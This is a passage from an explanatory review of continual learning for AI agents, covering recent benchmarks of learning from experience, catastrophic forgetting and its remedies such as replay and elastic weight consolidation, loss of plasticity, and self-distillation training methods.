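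In a sales forecasting task, an agent received a score of 0.945 and concluded that its last forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high. It then predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When the next score was 0.936, it concluded that this forecast had been too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It had lost its earlier reason to think that high forecasts were wrong. A forecast in between would have fitted both conclusions. The scores were also poor evidence for either conclusion, since each covered 75 predictions and they differed by less than 0.01.

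In the disease domain, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a study that measured the defining traits of only eight of them. Earlier studies had covered traits missing from this one. The agent decided that the other 28 groups came from "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, compared with an average maximum of 0.162. Asawa treats this as a refusal to revise a belief in response to evidence. It could equally be a failure to reuse old knowledge, because the agent already had the relevant evidence in its notes but did not think the notes applied.

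### An exam without a control run

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a ladder of five assignments from the same job. In one ladder, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists the bug fixes the old version lacks, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get them through a security review and write a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it never reaches count as failures.

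*Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of harness and model, all with fixed weights. In the first trial, an agent could submit once per level. If it failed, it learned which category of requirement it had missed and could submit once more in the second trial. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. In the second trial, it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement between trials was 5.3 percentage points.

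Neither figure measures the gain from experience, because the exam has no stateless run for comparison. The 47.7% completion rate reflects both what Opus 5 could already do and what it learned during the exam. The 5.3 points combine the effects of feedback and a second try, which would raise the pass rate somewhat even if the agent learned nothing. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a matched comparison in which the harness is reset before every task.

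Pass rates can also fall from level to level without any failure to learn. In the second trial, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. Part of this fall is automatic, since a task that fails at one level also fails at every later one. Later levels are also stricter, because an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a first-level checklist 57% of the time and a fifth-level one 33% of the time, even if no item depended on memory.

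The exam is more informative about harnesses and models. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27% of levels in the second trial with the Hermes-Agent harness but only 10% with OpenClaw. Newer models did not always do better. In the first trial, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 25% of levels, while its predecessor and successor each passed about 21%.

### Faster research, but not better results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on models newer than those in Continual Learning Bench. Agents worked on short machine learning research projects, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the formula behind a set of measurements. They had 30 minutes per project to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. Related projects came in sequences of three to five. In the stateful runs, the agent kept its session and files throughout the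 sequence, while in the stateless runs it began each project with nothing.

Besides the final result, Qin and colleagues measured how soon agents found good solutions, by averaging the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. If an agent finds a solution worth 0.80 after 6 minutes and never improves on it, the average is 0.80 × 24/30, or 0.64. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, the average is 0.40. The final result is the same in both cases, but the faster agent's average is 0.24 higher.

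| Agent | Gain in speed | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. The stateful agents led the stateless ones by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Experience mainly helped agents get started. Kimi K3, for example, reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. After adjusting for the time and quality of the first solution, Qin and colleagues found no remaining advantage from experience for any agent.

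Most of these comparisons were run only once. When the whole set was repeated three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, its speed gains varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain. The results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are large enough to trust, but those for the other three are much less certain.

Opus 5 may have gained less than Sonnet 4.6 because it already did well without experience, scoring 79.9 out of 100 compared with Sonnet's 70.3. Dividing each model's gain by its room for improvement does not remove the difference, since Sonnet closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score and Opus's score fell slightly. But some of the data contain random noise that no solution could predict, so Opus may have had less room to improve than its score suggests.

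A further experiment tested whether agents benefit from the content of their notes. Each project began in a fresh session, and agents could receive information from the past only through cards summarizing earlier experiments. Some agents got cards from related projects, some from unrelated projects, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the related ones. A stateful run can therefore show a gain over a stateless one because its notes contain useful lessons, but perhaps also because any careful notes about experiments prompt the agent to work more carefully. The experiment covered only one sequence of projects, so it doesn't settle whether this second effect occurs.

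### Tests of related abilities

Even an excellent memory can't help if the tasks in a sequence have little in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks that deliberately share reusable parts. They found that these sequences distinguished memory designs more clearly than ordinary sequences, which barely did so, and a tie between two memory systems may therefore be due to the benchmark.

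ImprintBench, introduced in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, tests whether a system has absorbed new facts well enough to use them. The facts come from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing preferences. For example, after a software library renames a function, a system might give the new name when asked but still use the old one in a program, because nothing in the request mentioned the change. ImprintBench tests for failures like this. It also tests whether a system replaces outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old ones and recognizes what it does not know. In the paper's tests, both systems that look facts up and systems trained on them showed systematic failures.

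*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests learning within a single game. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to discover the rules by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

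The test doesn't include a stateless run, but its design reduces the need for one. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and each must differ from existing video games, so prior knowledge should help very little. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That result is weak evidence about current systems because it predates Fable 5 and every later model. It is also weak evidence about whether an agent can keep knowledge for weeks, since most of the games take a person only a few minutes.

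### Short sequences, older models and fixed weights

The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands, and Qin and colleagues used no more than five projects in a row. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely between models. All these sequences are short compared with the thousands of tasks a person does in the first year of a new job. Short sequences favour plain context, because the whole history fits in the window. They also give little chance to skills that take a long time to build, and they hide the problems of an old and cluttered memory.

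There is little evidence about the newest models. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, with a top gain of 24.1% after small revisions to the averages. The exam and the research projects include Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. For Fable 5, the closest result to a published gain is Anthropic's comparison of *Slay the Spire* play with and without notes, which the company reported only as ratios. A 25% gain for a model released in February 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what the best systems can do in December, especially since Anthropic's ratios suggest that newer models make better use of notes.

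Almost all of these results also come from systems whose weights stay fixed. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compare ways of updating weights and observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context. Asawa and colleagues plan to add systems that update their weights, and the same definition of gain would apply to them. But gain on the benchmark's own tasks would not be enough to judge these systems. Training on tablib changes the same weights that hold everything else the model knows, so an agent could show a large gain on the tenth bug and have become worse at chemistry. An agent that only writes a bad note about tablib can delete it and be as capable as before.

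## Why further training damages what a network already knows

Training on tablib can make a model worse at chemistry because each update only reduces the error on the current examples. Nothing in ordinary training protects abilities that those examples don't use.

### A network that forgot how to add one

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment, published in 1989, in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. They first trained it on 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 5 + 1, until it got all of them right, and then on 17 sums involving the number 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had fallen to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

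People forget much more gradually than networks do. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered only slowly with their memory of the old ones.

French attributes forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Sharing weights also lets a network generalize, because learning from one example changes its response to similar ones. Some early remedies made each example activate only a few units, so that different examples had fewer units in common. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at handling new examples.

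Some networks that failed every old item after further training could relearn them very quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. Later work found that this was not always the case. A drop in a model's benchmark score therefore does not show how much training it would take to undo the damage.

### Forgetting with two weights

Even a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can have this problem. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 0.

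Training on A starts from weights of zero. Both of A's inputs are 1, so every step raises both weights equally, and training stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the prediction is 1. Training then continues on B alone. The prediction for B is 0.5, which is too high. B's second input is 0, so changing w₂ would not change the prediction, and training lowers only w₁ until the weights are (0, 0.5). The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

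The network can solve both A and B exactly with the weights (0, 1). Training on B alone doesn't reach those weights because nothing in B's data indicates that w₂ should rise to make up for the fall in w₁.

Ordinary training avoids this by mixing all the data. Suppose the network, with weights at (0, 0.5), trains on A again. Its prediction is 0.5 too low, so each weight rises by 0.25, to (0.25, 0.75). Training on B again changes them to (0, 0.75), which reduces the error on A to 0.25. Each further round halves the error, and the weights approach (0, 1). A language model can learn chemistry and Python in a single pretraining run for the same reason. Examples of both keep appearing, so when an update harms one, another soon repairs it.

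French reports something similar in rats, which learned to press a lever when they expected food. Rats that learned a 40-second wait first and an 8-second wait afterward took as long to relearn the 40-second wait as if they had never known it, while those that had learned both together could switch between them quickly.

### Keeping the old data

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. In the two-weight example, training with replay reaches (0, 1), as ordinary training does. Ibrahim and colleagues found that replaying a small share of the old text was enough, even for large models.

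The difficulty with replaying old training data is having the right data available. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that the amount of stored data has to grow with the number of tasks. A customer who deletes a project may want its records deleted too. For skills learned through reinforcement learning, the developer may also need to keep the old environments and tests running. A company that adapts someone else's model may never have had the model's original training data.

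Training on general data does not reliably protect what a network already knows. *CapTrack* (2026) compared further training on legal material with further training on Tulu 3, a broad public collection of instructions and preferences. Tulu 3 caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but preserved some other abilities better. Adding general examples did not reliably reduce forgetting either.

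How much old data a model needs probably depends on whether old and new behaviour compete for the same prompts. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a model divides its output between an old behaviour and a new one. If 5% of the training examples show the old behaviour, the best fit to the data produces it only 5% of the time, which is a poor result for a model meant to keep that behaviour. But a real model can learn to respond differently to prompts that look different, such as a chemistry question and a tablib bug, so a small share of old examples may preserve much more of the old behaviour.

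### Protecting the important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old data during the new training. After task A, it estimates how much each weight matters to A. It then trains on B with a penalty for moving the important weights:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the weight's *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the network's output on A is to that weight.

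In the two-weight example, A depends equally on both weights, so both values of F are 1. If L_B is half the squared error and λ is 1, the method has to minimize

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5), where the prediction is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so each is wrong by 0.25. Changing λ shifts error between A and B, but the two errors always add up to 0.5. With λ = 3, for example, the error is 0.125 on A and 0.375 on B.

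EWC misses the perfect solution because it rates each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering w₁ is harmless to A if w₂ rises by the same amount. The full Fisher matrix does, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and the minimum is at (0, 1). But for a model with 70 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so in practice EWC uses only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

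Even so, the method worked well on small networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then to read them with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to every weight equally prevented this but left the network unable to learn the new versions properly. With EWC, it learned the new versions and retained the earlier ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, and with it the agent learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on similar digit tasks and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes new learning slightly less efficient.

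EWC has to store the old value and the importance of every weight. For Llama 3 70B, at the precision used earlier, that adds 280 gigabytes to the model's 140. Penalties for several tasks can be combined into one, so the storage need not grow with every task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, add that estimating importance takes extra computation and bookkeeping, which is awkward when training runs across many chips. A developer adapting a language model would also have to choose examples that represent everything worth keeping, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues could measure importance for one game at a time.

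Averaging the weights of two models takes less computation than EWC, but it can produce the same compromise. If one model has weights (0.5, 0.5), which solve A, and the other has (0, 0.5), which solve B, their average is (0.25, 0.5), the same point EWC reached. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that such merging failed to repair forgetting even with only two networks.

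### Separate weights for each task

A system can also avoid overwriting A's weights by storing separate weights for B. It could keep (0.5, 0.5) for A and add a correction of (−0.5, 0) only on B. Both predictions are then exact, and changing the correction can't affect the prediction on A.

Complete copies of Llama 3 70B for a thousand customers would take 140 terabytes, while corrections covering only 1% of the weights would take 1.4 terabytes. The system also has to choose the right correction every time, which is easy if each customer has one but harder if a single conversation moves from tablib to chemistry. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent combined EWC with a few weights specific to each game, and needed another model to recognize which game it was playing.

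Isolation also prevents some useful transfer between tasks. If an agent discovers a better way to debug while working on tablib, and that discovery is stored only in tablib's correction, the lesson will not help with tenacity. Sharing weights allows this transfer, although it also causes forgetting.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method can reduce forgetting too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the settings, so that they could compare versions that had learned the new task equally well.

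Reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning improved the models on the new task but substantially weakened their other abilities, and the decline was greatest in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, still showed this trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on science questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. Their measure is the *KL divergence* between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

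KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities the two models give each answer. The divergence is zero if the models behave identically and becomes large if the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often.

Suppose the original model gets a question right half the time, usually in its own style. Two methods then train it to be right 99% of the time:

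| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in its usual style | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| Correct, in another style | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
| Wrong | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the model produced itself, so it keeps the original balance between styles. In this example, supervised training uses only answers from a writer who prefers the other style, so the model has to change much more to imitate them. The experiments were similar, since the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the science answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

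To test the explanation thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a tiny network that recognized digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for curves based on how far the weights had moved. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

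The training method itself mattered little. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that kept the tiny network as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. Training the language model only on its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, which also learns from failures. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise concluded that the main benefit comes from training on the model's own recent output. Output from a slightly earlier version of the model also worked, and it is more efficient to collect.

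This suggests that a model can learn more safely from its own work than from a textbook or another agent's records, but, as with GRPO, only if it sometimes produces good answers.

### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

Luo and colleagues tested the idea by training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on five newer and more varied tasks in order: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which the models might already have seen in pretraining and so could retain more easily.

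| Training | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning lost 11 to 14 points on the tasks they had learned, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more than 22. After training on all five tasks with GRPO, the model was worse at navigation than before any training. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced forgetting by perhaps half in this experiment, which is useful but far from enough for a model that must learn hundreds of tasks. A model trained with a modified method from Luo and colleagues, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most on earlier tasks, ended at 67.3%.

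Luo and colleagues also object to measuring KL divergence on the new task, and the two-weight example shows why. The weights (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same answer on B, so any measure computed only on B gives them the same distance from the original, even though (0, 0.5) loses half of A and (0, 1) loses none of it. Distance between weights is also a poor guide, because (0, 1) keeps all of A despite being further than (0, 0.5) from the original weights, (0.5, 0.5).

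Measuring the divergence on the old tasks gives a bound on how much scores there can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that, if scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on a set of prompts cannot change by more than the average of √(2 × KL) on those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt therefore limits the change to 0.2, or 20 percentage points. But a developer needs old prompts to measure this divergence, which brings back the problem of keeping old data. Measuring on the new task is more convenient, but it works only if changes there reflect changes on the old tasks.

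A larger divergence doesn't always go with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, a larger divergence went with more forgetting. On another, made of biomedical questions, it often went with less. Each comparison had only six data points, so the result is weak evidence against a general law, but it is a good reason not to rely on divergence as a safety check.

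The theory has a similar limit. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows that a form of reinforcement learning can leave old behaviour almost untouched, but the result assumes a training target that already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the comparison with supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on the target as well as the method. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether their law holds for the largest models.

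### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting, because a network can keep its old knowledge and still become bad at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues designed the experiments in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) to distinguish the two.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart thousands of pairs of image types, such as cats and houses, one pair at a time. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions.

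Another network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, starting with five and adding five at a time. It was still trained on the old kinds as new ones were added, which should have kept it from forgetting them. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The worst failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-shaped robot had to learn to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm, it did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt.

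Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks that could help explain this:

- **Dead units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, the training algorithm has no signal for changing its incoming weights, so it stops learning. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks.
- **Large weights.** The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to make training slower.
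- **Less variety.** More and more units did nearly the same thing, which left fewer distinct features for the next task to build on.

Training gradually uses up the variety that a network's random starting weights provide. But these three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening any of them. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, also made it worse, and about 60% of the units died.

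### Planting new units

*Continual backpropagation*, the remedy from Dohare and colleagues, keeps adding fresh random units. It works like ordinary training with an extra step:

1. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. From time to time, it picks the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
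3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced at once.

In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, continual backpropagation replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity entirely, and the network finished with an accuracy of 76%. Continual backpropagation also did better than every other method on the image pairs. For the walking robot, the researchers combined it with a small penalty on large weights, and the robot on the unchanging floor kept improving throughout the experiment.

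Simpler methods also helped. A penalty on large weights kept the network learning over at least 5,000 image pairs, and adding a little random noise to the weights worked well in several experiments. Training a network for a long time therefore does not inevitably cause loss of plasticity.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because repeating their experiments at that size would have cost far too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) came closer in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and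 measured how quickly it learned.

Early training on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The smallest started to get worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also slowed down, so mixing the data prevents forgetting but not loss of plasticity.

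Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and about 6.7 times as many for a model ten times larger. The first figure roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with about a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens.

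For 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, four times as much text as Llama 3 70B was trained on. This estimate is very rough, because it applies the formula to a model more than 200 times larger than any in the experiment. If it is even approximately right, large models can be trained much longer before the decline begins. The effect was also far smaller than the walking robot's collapse, and differences between languages often hid it.

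Loss of plasticity therefore seems a less urgent obstacle than forgetting for a model that learns on the job. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its old sums within 15 rounds of practice, while the language models learned slightly more slowly after billions of tokens. The main reason for caution is that the Vietnamese experiment did not test reinforcement learning, where Dohare and colleagues saw the worst failures and which developers now use for much of their training.

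It is also unclear whether continual backpropagation would be the right remedy. Many units became inactive in some of the language models, including over 95% of those in one layer of a model with 53 million weights. But in the model with 12 million weights, the number of inactive units stopped rising while learning continued to get worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause for the decline in learning.

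### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm (*Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital podcast interview, 2026). He proposes giving every weight its own *step size*, which controls how far the weight moves in each update, and having the network learn these step sizes from experience. He also proposes that the network keep trying out new units, as in continual backpropagation.

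The published experiments on continual backpropagation do not show that it reduces forgetting. They tested whether it prevents loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new things, which Dohare and colleagues distinguish from forgetting. The network that learned pairs of image classes never had to remember earlier pairs, and the one that learned 100 kinds of object could still train on all its old data. New units might reduce forgetting by letting the network store new knowledge without overwriting the old, but experiments would need to test this separately.

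The idea about step sizes is more relevant, but in the two-weight example it helps only in some cases. If the network has already learned A with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and then trains on B alone, no choice of step sizes will stop it from forgetting A as it learns B. Only w₁ affects the prediction for B, so a smaller step size for w₁ only makes the network reach (0, 0.5) more slowly.

But suppose w₁ had a step size one tenth that of w₂ from the beginning. Training on A would then give roughly (0.09, 0.91), because the weights would rise in proportion to their step sizes. Training on B would lower w₁ to zero, and the prediction for A would fall only from 1 to 0.91. The right step sizes can prevent most of the forgetting, but they have to be set before the network learns A. To find them, the network would need earlier experience with tasks like A and B, from which it could learn that w₁ will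 have to change later.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, draws a similar conclusion in the interview. He doesn't think developers could start updating an existing model with these algorithms. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. Sutton says they hope to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years.

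Sutton is right that forgetting is not a fixed property of neural networks. With mixed training, one set of weights can hold an enormous range of knowledge, and replay prevents most forgetting when the old data is available. But making forgetting "totally curable" is still a research goal, because nobody has yet shown that a large language model can learn from a long stream of new experience, without its old data, and keep everything else it knows.

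## Methods that write new experience into the weights

Suppose tablib's maintainers want the agent to add a changelog entry with every fix, even when nothing in its context window mentions changelogs. The developer could fine-tune the model on old patches that have such entries. But the model would also learn to imitate everything else about those patches, and this kind of training causes a lot of forgetting. Researchers have looked for methods that reduce these side effects. Some change what the model learns from, some change only a few of its parameters, and others redesign the network so that parts of it learn at different speeds.

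### Learning from an example without copying it

Models forget less when they train on their own output, but reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a folder of good patches does not provide one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an example of a good answer in its context window, while the student has only the question. They call the method *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), and each round has three steps:

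1. The student answers the question.
2. The teacher reads the question, the example and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for every token along the way.
3. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With x for the question, c for the example and y for the answer, the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

L(θ) = KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c))

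In practice, swapping the two sides of this formula worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves too.

Suppose the student has just fixed a bug and assigns a 5% probability to opening the changelog next and 95% to submitting the patch. The teacher, which has been shown an example patch with a changelog entry, assigns 80% to opening the changelog. Training raises the student's 5% towards 80%. Where the example makes no difference, as in the syntax of a Python loop, the student and teacher already assign nearly the same probabilities, so training changes almost nothing.

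The method needs a teacher that is better than the student but still close to it. On a test of calling software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 42% of the questions correctly by itself, as the student, and 100% with an example in its context, as the teacher. The perfect score is weak evidence of skill because each example contained the right call, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid every time. Measured by KL divergence, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model fine-tuned on the same examples was.

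Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model in turn on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. With SDFT, it learned each skill and kept the others. Its performance on each skill dropped under supervised fine-tuning as soon as training moved to the next. They also tested whether the model could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which it had not seen in pretraining. Some questions were directly about these facts, and others relied on them indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

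| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT did almost as well as a model that used search to find and read the right article. Search requires no training, so a developer might choose it instead. But the search in this test always found the right article, and real searches sometimes don't.

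SDFT may be more useful for skills, which are harder to look up. One experiment trained the reasoning model Olmo 3 on medical questions that came with only the final answers. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to write shorter answers, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, it kept most of its reasoning and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

The quality of the teacher limits the method. With a 3-billion-weight model, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning, because the model was too poor at learning from the example in its context. With 7 billion weights it did 4 points better, and with 14 billion, 7 points better. SDFT also takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student sometimes copies the teacher's phrasing and begins an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. Larger changes in behaviour are also difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble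 turning a model that answered directly into one that reasoned at length first.

*iSDFT* (2026) criticises SDFT for training the student to match the teacher fully, which it calls a "maximum-plasticity choice". If a patch reflects one maintainer's odd habit, SDFT still trains the student to fully match a teacher that has just read that patch. The paper's alternative lets the developer choose how much of the teacher's extra information the student absorbs.

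### Learning from an error message

An agent at work gets few perfect examples, but it sees plenty of error messages and complaints. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put this feedback in the teacher's context. Their method, *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), does not ask the teacher for a new answer. It has the teacher read the student's attempt again in light of the feedback, and gives each token an advantage:

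Aₜ = ln(π(yₜ | x, f) / π(yₜ | x))

Here yₜ is the token, x is the question and f is the feedback. Both probabilities are also conditional on the tokens before yₜ. The advantage is positive if the feedback raises the token's probability and negative if it lowers it.

In one example of SDPO, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher assigns a lower probability mainly to the part of the code that sets the end of the range. If the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty token from 90% to 10%, that token's advantage is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while tokens that the feedback does not affect get advantages near zero. GRPO cannot single out the faulty token this way. SDPO can also learn from a single failed attempt if the error message is informative.

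Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 131 programming contest problems. When one attempt at a problem succeeded, the teacher could also read it while judging the failed attempts. SDPO raised the model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model was scored on the same problems it had practised on, using half of each problem's tests for practice, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on new problems. On science and tool-use tasks with separate practice and test questions, and no feedback beyond right or wrong, SDPO's average lead was smaller, with 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%.

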